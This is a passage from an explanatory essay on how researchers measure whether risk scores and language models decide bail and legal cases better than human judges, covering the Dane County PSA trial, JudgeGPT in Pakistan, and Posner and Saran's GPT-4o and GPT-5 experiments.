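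All these gains are simulations on old cases, and they assume that judges would follow the model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which a tool recommended job programmes for unemployed people, and caseworkers largely ignored it. New Jersey jailed far fewer people before trial after adopting risk scores, but such changes often come with other reforms, so the effect of the scores is hard to isolate. Finding out what judges do with a score requires an experiment such as the one in Dane County, Wisconsin. A more powerful model might predict better, but the outcomes for people who were jailed would still be missing.

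### Judges with other aims

A judge may release a risky defendant so that he can keep his job or look after his children. If so, the model beats her only at a task she wasn't trying to do. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias, and they address it by considering each of the judge's possible aims separately.

In the simulation, jailing people by their risk of missing court also cut new arrests by 11.1 per cent and arrests for violent crimes by 15 per cent. This matters because judges might care more about violence than about missed hearings. They might also want to avoid worsening racial disparities. Under the model, 90.1 per cent of the people in jail would have come from racial or ethnic minorities, compared with 88.9 per cent under the judges. But the model kept almost all of its advantage when the team barred it from jailing more black or Hispanic defendants than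 the judges had.

The data included nothing on jobs or families, so the team used a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia to address those aims. Eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. The team reasons that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. This is the weakest of the replies, because judges might follow official guidelines to protect themselves from blame when a released defendant commits a crime.

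The law supports the team's case more than the evidence from Philadelphia does. If a statute tells judges to consider only flight risk, a judge who weighs a defendant's job for its own sake is pursuing an aim the legislature didn't give her. Many people might still prefer her decisions, but they would then be criticizing the statute.

### Measuring discrimination

Missing outcomes also make bias harder to measure. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, say that a tool discriminates if it recommends release more often for white defendants than for black defendants who would behave the same way if released. To calculate this, they needed to know how many people in each group would misbehave if the court released everyone.

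No judge releases every defendant, so researchers estimated how many would reoffend if all were released by extending the trend across existing judges. Suppose three judges with similar cases release 70, 80 and 90 per cent of defendants, and 15, 18 and 21 per cent of those released reoffend. If the trend continued in a straight line, the rate at full release would be 24 per cent.

Arnold and colleagues used 595,186 New York cases handled by 268 judges. They estimated that 34.6 per cent of white defendants and 43.6 per cent of black defendants would miss court or face a new arrest if released. They built a risk model much like the earlier one, again without race, and set it to recommend release at the city's actual rate of 73 per cent. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A simpler model,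 resembling a widely used risk tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

Most of the gap was among defendants who would have misbehaved if released. The estimates imply that the model would have released about 65 per cent of the white defendants in this group and 49 per cent of the black defendants. Among defendants who would have behaved, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Whether this counts as discrimination depends on the fairness criterion, and Arnold and colleagues chose equal error rates. As with COMPAS, biased policing could also distort the arrest figures.

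Selective labels mattered little here. An estimate that used only released defendants was 1.2 points lower, a borderline statistically significant difference. That is reassuring for New York, where judges released almost three-quarters of defendants, but a court that jails most defendants would have far fewer known outcomes to extrapolate from.

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, the same three economists (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) trace the gap to inputs that differ by race among people with the same potential for misconduct. If police stop black residents more often, for example, a black defendant who would return for trial may have more past arrests on file than a white defendant who would also return. Their method estimates such differences and removes them from the inputs. In the New York data, it eliminated the discrimination, by their measure, and made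 the predictions more accurate because it also corrected for the missing outcomes. Its estimates still depend on judges receiving cases more or less at random.

### Ranges that assume less

The line through the three judges' results is a guess about people whom none of them released. The most lenient judge freed 900 of 1,000 people, and 189 reoffended. If she had freed everyone, the number of reoffenders would have been between 189 and 289, or 18.9 to 28.9 per cent. The straight line gives 24 per cent, in the middle of that range, but a curve that bends upwards at the end would fit the three judges' results nearly as well.

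Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, show how to compute such ranges with few assumptions. They assume that cases reach judges as if at random, and that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or jailing people. The second assumption fails if some judges also impose stricter supervision on the people they release. They do not need the common assumption that judges rank defendants in the same order, so that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge does. Statistical tests often reject that assumption, and Kolesár and colleagues prove that it does not narrow the range in settings like bail, where a jailed person cannot commit the misconduct in question.

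In the New York cases, the method gave usefully narrow ranges for a policy of releasing everyone. The ranges were also narrow enough to confirm a racial disparity in the judges' own decisions, so this finding doesn't depend on the shape of a line.

The method revealed nothing about another policy, under which the city would order the strictest 90 per cent of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient 10 per cent. The strict judges might meet that rate by releasing additional defendants whom no judge had ever released, and no record shows what such people would do. To get a useful range, Kolesár and colleagues had to assume a limit on how often judges disagree, which they set using data from São Paulo, where panels of judges rule on the same case. New York bail judges sit alone and may disagree more or less often.

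Whether court records can be used to evaluate a reform can therefore depend on its details. Kolesár and colleagues also studied Massachusetts prosecutors, who differ in how often they drop minor charges. The records can show what would happen if the most lenient prosecutors took over everyone's cases, because those prosecutors have already handled similar ones. The estimates suggest that crime would fall. If the other prosecutors instead had to drop charges at the same rate, the records would support that conclusion only with further assumptions about whose charges they would drop. An automated adjudicator raises the same difficulty wherever it would release people whom no judge has released.

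Missing outcomes also complicate the search for a fairer tool. American employment law forbids a hiring method that disadvantages a protected group if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study how to tell whether such an alternative exists. They define a frontier of decision rules that can't be made more accurate for either group, or fairer between groups, without getting worse on another of these measures. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the decision rates are across groups. They then test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current rule on the frontier. If none would, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the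 missing outcomes are.

Some improvements don't depend on the missing outcomes. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and in each the court releases 50 people of a recognisable type, of whom 30 reoffend. Jailing all 50 would replace 30 mistaken releases with 20 mistaken jailings in each group, whatever the people already in jail would have done if released. This calculation treats jailing a harmless person as no worse than releasing an offender, which a legal system that presumes innocence would probably reject. The method has not yet been tried on real court records. To identify the frontier exactly rather than as a range, Liu and colleagues must assume that among people with similar files, the missing outcomes resemble the recorded ones, and the gang tattoo breaks that assumption too.

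### What COMPAS would have scored

Counterfactual fairness involves a different missing outcome. COMPAS scored every defendant in the Broward County data, but nobody knows what score a black defendant would have received had he been white. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimated ranges for the effect of such a change in race on the score. They used a program and some background knowledge to draw a causal diagram of which characteristics affect which, then sampled thousands of ways hidden causes could have produced the data.

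The paper's main result is that being black raises the chance of a score above 5 by 23 to 28 percentage points, but only through shared background causes, such as the neighbourhood a person comes from. This range is narrow largely because it restates the observed gap between black defendants and everyone else, which was 25.4 points. The diagram has no path by which race itself affects the score, which rules out, for example, that police gave someone a longer record because of his race. The background causes therefore have to account for the entire gap.

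COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race under the original definition, simply because of the diagram's structure. Rho and colleagues think the background effect should count as unfair anyway, since a program might infer where people live and penalise them for it. They acknowledge that finding the diagram or grouping the races differently could change the results. For sex, the ranges were too wide to support a conclusion.

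### Guilt, liability and desert

The methods for bail start from people whose outcomes the court observed, and extend what it learned to the rest. A judge who released every defendant would eventually learn which of them came back for trial. These methods do not work for verdicts, because a criminal court never observes whether a defendant was guilty, and would not find out even by acquitting everyone. If an analyst calculated the range for a machine's error rate as in the first example, it would run from 0 to 100 per cent.

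If random assignment gives two judges similar cases, and one convicts 70 per cent of defendants while the other convicts 50 per cent, their error rates must add up to at least 20 per cent. The records can't show whether the strict judge is convicting innocent people or the lenient one is acquitting guilty people. DNA evidence sometimes settles a case years later, but lawyers look for it mainly on behalf of people in prison and seldom after an acquittal, so the cases it settles are a selective sample too.

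Civil liability has the same problem, as in the case of the smudged camera lens. Someone could inspect the lenses in a random sample of old claims, but that would mean gathering new evidence, and it would help only in disputes about facts.

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately avoided studying sentencing, even though courts record whether people reoffend after release. Besides preventing reoffending, a sentence is supposed to deter others, punish wrongdoing and take account of remorse, and their data measured none of these. A machine that predicted reoffending better than a judge might therefore still choose worse sentences. Better data could help measure deterrence, but no data would show how many years in prison a bank robber deserves.

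## Randomised trials with sitting judges

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 randomised whether the judge at a defendant's first court appearance saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). A computer calculated the PSA for every case, but the judge received it in only about half. Court staff numbered cases as they came in, which made the allocation essentially random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The research papers call the officials who made the decisions judges, but the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* identifies them as court commissioners.

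The judge chose between a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit, and cash bail, which keeps him in jail until he pays. Imai (2025) gives the PSA's scoring rules in slides for a talk on the trial. Under these rules, a 22-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and two missed court dates in the past two years scores 5 out of 6 for both the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime. For missing court, he gets 1 point for the charge, 1 for the conviction and 4 for the missed dates, and the total of 6 converts to a 5. For a new crime, the same facts add 3, 1 and 2 points, his age adds 2, and the total of 8 also converts to a 5. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. The PSA doesn't use the police officer's sworn account of the arrest, which the judge also had, or what the defence lawyer sometimes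 told the judge about the defendant's job and family.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. The judge saw the PSA in 948 of them and decided without it in 943. The paper presents its results as an illustration of its method, not as the trial's final results. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) gave the county a final report on the whole trial in January 2024.

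### How the unknown number cancels out

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who is then arrested for a new crime, or sets cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Court records show the first kind of error but not the second, because of selective labels, so nobody can calculate how often the judges were wrong, with or without the PSA. The trial still shows how much the PSA changed their error rate.

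Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 cases.

| | Judge alone | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested | 220 | 200 |
| Signature bond, not arrested | 530 | 550 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

Let *H* be the number of people in each group who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Without the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds to 530 of them, so she set needless cash bail for *H* − 530. With the PSA, she set it for *H* − 550. Random assignment makes *H* the same in both groups, apart from random variation, so she set needless cash bail for 20 fewer people with the PSA.

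There were also 20 fewer mistaken releases, so the PSA prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases. If *H* is 600, errors fell from 290 to 250, and if it is 700, they fell from 390 to 350. The records can't show which, but the difference is 40 either way. In general:

change in error rate = change in share released and arrested − change in share released and not arrested

Someone who thinks a needless cash bail is twice as bad as a mistaken release can multiply the last term by two.

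The argument requires the PSA to affect defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if judges told defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved. It also requires that seeing the PSA in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next. A judge who learns from the scores what a risky defendant looks like may decide her unaided cases differently, which would hide part of the PSA's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible, but that doesn't stop a judge from learning across defendants. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to the score in different ways, and found that these differences can change the estimated effect.

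The definition of an error is also rough. Some defendants pay cash bail and are released, while some with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities want them held. Cash bail also counts as correct for any defendant who would have offended on a signature bond, even one who would have paid the bail and offended anyway.

### What the PSA changed

Judges departed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1 per cent of cases when they had not seen it and in 24.5 per cent when they had. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Judges therefore paid some attention to the PSA, but they still overrode it in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient. The overall rate of cash bail was almost the same, at 25 per cent without the PSA and 26 per cent with it.

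Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the judges' error rate, overall or for any group by race or sex. The article shows its estimates only in charts, but Imai's slides give the numbers of cases, which allow a rough check.

| | Judge alone | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, not arrested | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |
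| Total | 943 | 948 |

The share of cases that ended in a mistaken release was 1.07 percentage points lower with the PSA, and the share with needless cash bail was 0.67 points lower. The error rate was therefore about 1.7 points lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 9.0 points lower to 5.5 points higher. The slides show new arrests in 28 per cent of cases and the article shows 25 per cent, so they seem to use slightly different outcome data, but the uncertainty should be similar.

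The trial found no measurable gain in accuracy, but that interval is wide enough that the PSA could have prevented or caused 5 errors in every 100 cases. A trial would need around 25,000 cases to estimate the change to within 2 points either way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial as the first of its kind in real courts and conclude from its null result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. That conclusion is fair for a tool that adds up points for nine facts, but a better predictor, or one that judges trusted more, might have a larger effect.

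Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which showing judges the PSA would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with high scores and a warning flag for violence. That would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), a Dane County official, announced that all eligible defendants in custody would have a PSA from January 2020, four years before the final report.

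### A machine that never decided a case

The trial had no group in which the PSA's recommendation took effect automatically, so the cancellation doesn't apply to the PSA alone. The difference between its error rate and the judges' can only be estimated as a range.

When the PSA and the judge agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the comparison of their errors. In 195 of the 943 cases that judges decided without the PSA, it recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, and court records show what those people did. In another 89 cases, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, so nobody knows what those people would have done on a signature bond. The judges made 89 errors that the PSA would have avoided if none of those people would have been arrested, and avoided 89 errors that the PSA would have made if all of them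 would have been. The difference between the two error counts could therefore fall anywhere in a range 178 errors wide, or 19 percentage points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by using the other half of the trial, in which judges saw the recommendations. When a signature bond was recommended, these judges chose one more often than judges who did not see the recommendation, so outcomes are on record for more of the people recommended for one.

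Even a wide range can settle some questions. Suppose 60 per cent of the 195 stayed out of trouble. The PSA would then have imposed 117 needless cash bails that the judges avoided, while the judges could have imposed at most 89 that the PSA would have avoided. By this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more needless cash bail than the judges, but found no clear difference in mistaken releases.

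Whether the PSA would have done worse than the judges overall depends on how bad each error is. For new crimes, the judges do better, at the 5 per cent significance level, if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. If the two are equally bad, the result is inconclusive, except for non-white defendants, for whom the PSA had the higher error rate. An earlier version of the article (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. No weighting from 0.01 to 100 showed the PSA to be better.

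The New York study, in which a model outperformed judges in simulations, compared the two at the same jailing rate. In the Dane County cases, the PSA recommended cash bail 36 per cent of the time and judges set it only 25 per cent of the time, so the two studies' results may only seem to conflict. A harsher rule will usually produce more needless cash bail, even if it ranks defendants well. Some of the PSA's poor results may therefore come from the local formula that converts scores into recommendations, which the county could revise without changing the scores.

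### A language model on the same cases

The same method can test any machine whose decision can be computed for every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in April 2024. They gave the model the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judges and would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail in every group. Its rate of mistaken releases generally did not differ significantly from theirs.

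This is weak evidence about current models. Llama 3 had to give its decision before its explanation, so it couldn't work through the case first. The leading models of late 2026 reason at length before they answer, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Llama 3 also had to set cash bail if the risks were "too high", which the prompt didn't define, and a different instruction might have made it more lenient. But a stronger model would still have had only a dozen facts about each defendant, and couldn't have worked out from them what the police officer wrote. The data are public, so researchers could run a newer model on the same cases without another trial.

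A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, may allow a closer comparison. *Triage Score* (2026) reports that judges there made the first release decision online from paper files, without a hearing, and that the researchers could see everything the judges saw. This makes estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released more reliable than in New York, where judges might have noticed things the files left out, such as a gang tattoo.

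### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested a chatbot that can help with almost any part of a judge's work. JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes for passages relevant to each question. The team randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of those in Pakistan's trial courts, to three groups:

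| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | Six lectures on using it in judicial work |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law |
| 182 | No | General course on technology and law |

The targeted training greatly increased use. Judges given the targeted lectures logged in about 56 times and sent 212 prompts on average, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges who had access but were given only the general course.

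Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, not by judge, and the latest figures were for 2024, before the control group had begun its course. For the court results, Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted lectures in the first wave, in March 2024. They estimate that courts in the median district, where this share was about 20 per cent, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Appeals fell by less than 1 per cent of the average rate, and this result did not hold under the strictest statistical corrections.

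Chance partly decided which judges were in the first wave, but the judges had volunteered for the study. Districts with more volunteers would tend to have a larger share of their judges in that wave, and their courts might have been speeding up anyway. The team checked the districts' earlier trends and found little difference. The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If a fifth of the judges account for a 6.3 per cent rise in a district's output, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases. That is a large effect for a chatbot they opened once or twice a week, though it is possible if they also helped their colleagues to work faster.

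In the chat logs, nearly 60 per cent of judges' prompts sought information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked the model to do the substantive work by assessing what the right decision was, supplying the reasoning, or writing an order with little guidance. Targeted training led judges to use the model more for summarising and improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where it is more likely to invent an answer.

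Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. The logs mostly support this, but the last group of prompts raises doubt. If a judge signed a reply to one of those prompts unchanged, JudgeGPT in effect decided the case. The logs don't show how often this happened, because they record what judges asked but not what they did with the replies.

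### Why faster courts may not be fairer

The number of cases resolved includes wrong decisions as well as right ones, so it can't show whether JudgeGPT made decisions more just. A judge could raise it by dismissing every claim unread. Speed matters in Pakistan, which has 2.26 million pending cases and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, and someone who waits years for a correct judgment about his land has also suffered an injustice. But a faster court is an improvement only if its decisions are about as good as before.

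Mehmood and colleagues use appeals as evidence that judges did not rush, since rushed decisions should have led more losers to appeal. But people appeal when they can afford it and expect to win, so a poor tenant who wrongly loses may not appeal. Well-written reasons could also persuade people to accept a bad decision. The rate at which higher courts reversed the judgments would be more informative, but in Pakistan reversals take years.

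The team also had a GPT model compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model chose the later judgment about 59 per cent of the time for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42 per cent for the control group. The pooled assessments of two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choice in 71 per cent of a sample of pairs, and the lawyers agreed with each other in 73 per cent. This is some evidence that the writing didn't get worse. But comparing texts can't show whether the judge believed the right witness, and a GPT model may be biased towards prose that another GPT model helped to write.

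### What a trial of a machine judge would need

The direct way to test a machine that decides alone is to add a group of cases in which its decisions take effect. For bail, the court would then see what happened to everyone the machine released, so the cancellation would work for the machine as it does for the judges.

However, the cancellation requires defendants to behave the same way whoever decided their case. A defendant who knows that a machine set his release conditions might take them less seriously, or resent them and stay away from court. The researchers could prevent this only by hiding who had decided, which would be hard to defend when someone's liberty is at stake. If they told defendants, they could still compare total arrests and days in jail, including any effect of their reactions to the machine, but they could no longer work out the difference in needless detention.

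In disputes about liability or guilt, no later event reveals the right answer, so a randomised trial would show only that one side won more often when the machine decided. To learn which decisions were right, the researchers would also have to investigate a sample of the cases themselves.

### Could such a trial be ethical?

In Pakistan, the judges gave informed consent and two ethics boards approved the study. But the decisions affect the litigants, and what they are owed depends on who decides their cases. In both trials a human judge made the final decision, so every litigant still had the decision-maker that the law provides. A trial of a machine judge would deprive some litigants, chosen at random, of that decision-maker.

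Supporters could reply that a defendant's release already depends partly on chance, because some judges are more lenient than others and nobody asks defendants to consent to the judge on duty. If experts don't know whether the machine or the judge decides better, a trial doesn't knowingly give either group worse treatment, and refusing to find out leaves everyone with a system that may be worse. This is a good argument for allowing some trials, but a machine, unlike a judge, has no legal authority to decide cases until a legislature grants it. Researchers and a court administrator therefore could not properly run such a trial on their own.

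A bail trial could provide most of the evidence about accuracy with fewer moral objections if it never let a machine jail anyone whom a judge would release. Releasing that person already shows whether the machine was right. Outcomes are missing for people like the 89 in Dane County for whom the judge set cash bail and the machine recommended a signature bond. A court could randomly choose some of these defendants and follow the machine's recommendation, which would supply the missing outcomes without treating anyone more harshly than the judge intended. The risk would fall on possible victims of those released, who wouldn't have consented either, so a legislature might reasonably exclude people charged with violence. The trial would then provide no evidence about the machine's accuracy for those defendants.

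Consent is more practical in small disputes about money. Both parties to an arbitration could agree to be randomly assigned to a machine or a human, and anyone who lost before the machine could have a new hearing before a human. The stakes would be limited and the mistakes mostly reversible. But people who agree to this may differ from those who refuse, so the results might not apply to courts that give litigants no choice. Consent also means much less when a defendant in custody is told that the machine can hear his case today but that he must wait until Monday for a judge.

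## Machines and human judges deciding the same test cases

Researchers can use invented cases to compare a machine with human judges on questions of guilt or liability without putting any litigant at risk. Legal scholars already run experiments in which judges read a case file and decide it as they would in court. A researcher can give the same file to a language model and compare the decisions. Researchers can also change one fact in the file at a time and see whether the decision changes, which nobody can do with a real case. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues applied the same design to an experiment on mock jurors.

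### A war crimes appeal

In one such experiment, by Spamann and Klöhn, 31 US federal judges decided the appeal modelled on Perišić's. Each judge read one of four versions, which paired one of two precedents with one of two defendants. One precedent required proof that the commander had "specifically directed" his aid toward the crimes, which favoured reversing his conviction. The other required no such proof, which favoured upholding it. Ante Horvat, the sympathetic defendant, regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, the unsympathetic one, mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students.

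Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version. The differences they report between the groups imply that these shares upheld the conviction:

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

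Sympathy strongly influenced the judges, who upheld 93 per cent of Vuković's convictions and 56 per cent of Horvat's. It had no clear effect on the students or GPT-4o, but precedent influenced both. GPT-4o upheld 98 per cent of convictions when the precedent favoured upholding and 76 per cent when it favoured reversal. The judges did the opposite, upholding 65 per cent when the precedent favoured upholding and 86 per cent when it favoured reversal. Only about eight judges read each version, so that result may be due to chance.

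Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning it decides by legal rules alone. They place the judges closer to legal realism, which holds that judges also respond to morality, policy and consequences. The formalist label fits GPT-4o only loosely, because the model reversed in only about a quarter of its runs when the precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that it is biased towards upholding convictions, perhaps because most real appeals fail. Overall, GPT-4o reached the decision the precedent favoured 61 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the judges.

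The judges' written reasons didn't reveal what had influenced their decisions, and none mentioned sympathy. Three judges, apparently by mistake, voted to reverse the conviction although their reasons supported upholding it. Spamann and Klöhn corrected those votes in the data. GPT-4o never contradicted itself in this way, though the judges had only an hour to read the file and decide.

### Trying to make GPT-4o judge like a judge

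Posner and Saran tried six ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it said 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction, whichever version of the case it had read. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it. Precedent also stopped having a clear effect.

They then gave GPT-4o an article by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. It predicted that two of those judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when told to adopt each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. In the role of the realist, it gave policy reasons for the result that the precedent already favoured. Telling it that it was a subject in a social science experiment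 didn't change the outcome either.

Sympathy had a measurable effect only when GPT-4o assessed the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards how the judges behaved, but by their own description the model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

In the abstract of their 2025 working paper, Posner and Saran call GPT-4o "a formalist judge, not a human judge". Results from newer models were more mixed. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, as did GPT-4.1 at one setting, but Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic one at one setting. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathy cues because its input limit forced them to summarise some documents. That explanation is doubtful, since the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received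 in full.

They also report that in 12 of 14 further tests, which covered six newer models and other settings of GPT-4o, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But a model can be closer to the students and still be far from both groups. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the students by 33 percentage points on average and from the judges by about 60. A model that always followed the precedent, which the students did not, would show gaps of roughly that size.

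### A car accident

One objection to the war crimes case was that judges rarely see anything like it. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) therefore used a more ordinary dispute, the choice-of-law case from an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann that Posner described in his lecture. Beatrice Parker is badly hurt in a car that her friend is driving, and a court has valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but Kansas caps such damages at $250,000. Both friends live in one of these states, and the accident happens in the other. The judge sits in a third state and must decide only which state's law applies.

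A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the place where the accident happened, a rule that leaves little to weigh. A court in South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, a standard that calls for judgment. Klerman and Spamann nevertheless treated the law of the friends' shared home state as the right answer, because South Dakota's supreme court had favoured it in two earlier cases. They also varied which of the friends was more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case in all.

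Sixty-one federal judges had 50 minutes each to decide. They reached the designated answer 52 per cent of the time, and sympathy had no clear effect on their decisions.

| Court | Designated answer | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas law (cap) | 3 of 5 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska law (no cap) | 7 of 8 |
| South Dakota | Kansas law (cap) | 6 of 23 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law (no cap) | 16 of 25 |

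GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, gave the designated answer in all 200 of its runs, 25 for each version. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 92, GPT-4o with 90, o4-mini with 79 and Llama 4 Maverick with 75. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.

GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the shared home state, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. Its score is almost the same as the judges', but it comes from applying one state's doctrine in both states. GPT-5's perfect scores come from answering eight closely related questions 25 times each, which is strong evidence that it handles this problem reliably but much weaker evidence about other problems. As Posner and Saran acknowledge, repeated runs are more like asking one person again than asking 200 people.

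### What counts as a mistake

Posner and Saran themselves doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer. The legal commentary that the state's courts follow says that the shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship, and it lists other contacts for courts to consider. One judge chose Kansas law because the car came from a Kansas rental firm and Parker was treated in Kansas. That is an ordinary legal argument, even if other judges would reject it.

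This matters a great deal for the main result because 48 of the 61 judges received the South Dakota version, and those judges made 26 of the 29 departures from the designated answers.

But some of those judges were plainly wrong. After the accident, the driver moves to the state where the court sits. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota departures, the judge concluded that the friends had no shared home state because of where they lived by the time of the trial. Under the law, what matters is where they lived when the accident happened, so these departures can't be defended as wise judging.

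The judges may also have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31 per cent of cases, whereas the designated answers called for it in 46 per cent. In Wyoming, two judges avoided it by invoking an exception for public policy. A realist could defend them by arguing that the cap would leave a disfigured woman with a third of what a court had found she was owed. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, including the Kansas court in 2019, after the experiment had ended.

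It is less clear that the South Dakota judges were pursuing justice. None of the 17 who wrongly avoided the cap there mentioned it, and nine had used the wrong date. They may have made that mistake more readily because they preferred the result, but their opinions can't show this. The sample is also too small to establish that judges were avoiding the cap at all.

The same decisions therefore produce very different scores, depending on what the scorer counts as an error:

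| What counts as an error | Judges correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Any departure from the designated answer | 52% | 100% |
| Departures in Wyoming, and those in South Dakota that used the wrong date | 72% | 100% |
| Only departures in Wyoming | 95% | 100% |
| Applying the cap | 69% | 50% |

A strict formalist would use the top row. Someone who thinks that standards give judges real discretion would choose one of the middle two, where GPT-5 keeps its perfect score but its lead shrinks. The bottom row reflects an extreme realist view that a judge should avoid an unjust cap whatever the law says, and there the judges do better than GPT-5. Few realists would go that far, since a judge who always ignored the cap would in effect repeal a statute. More runs of GPT-5 could not show which row is right, because that depends on what judges are supposed to do.

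Posner and Saran lean towards the human judges. In their paper on the war crimes appeal, they argue that anyone who thinks GPT-4o was the better judge must also think that law students would make better judges than professionals do. Posner asked in a lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's summary.

The realist's argument is weaker than it looks. Students lack experience with witnesses, lawyers and the effects of a ruling, but the experiment tested none of these. They could be worse judges overall and still be better at reading a precedent in an unfamiliar field of law. The realist also has to explain why a commander's later work for reconciliation should affect a ruling on whether he helped others commit crimes years earlier. Even if judges should show mercy, it would more naturally affect his sentence than the definition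 of the crime.

Posner and Saran's best argument for realism is that legislatures can't foresee every case, so someone must be able to depart from a rule when it produces an absurd result. A machine that never departs from rules would be dangerous in those cases. This argument doesn't depend on either experiment, and neither included such a case, unless the cap counts as one. The experiments show that some models follow the law where human judges often don't, but they don't show that these models would follow it when the result would be disastrous.

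Posner and Saran (2025), in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, concluded that AI should support human judgment instead of trying to replicate it. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise the related hope that language models can make judging more objective by leaving less to judges' own choices. The scores in the table support part of their concern. Someone still has to choose the theory of law, though a machine can then apply it with perfect consistency.

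Using real rulings as the benchmark has the same problem. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the disputed legal text in eight federal appeals was ambiguous, and its answers differed from the court's half the time, as would be expected from a coin toss. But good judges differ on whether a text is ambiguous, so some of the disagreements may not have been the model's mistakes.

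### Sentences compared with an average

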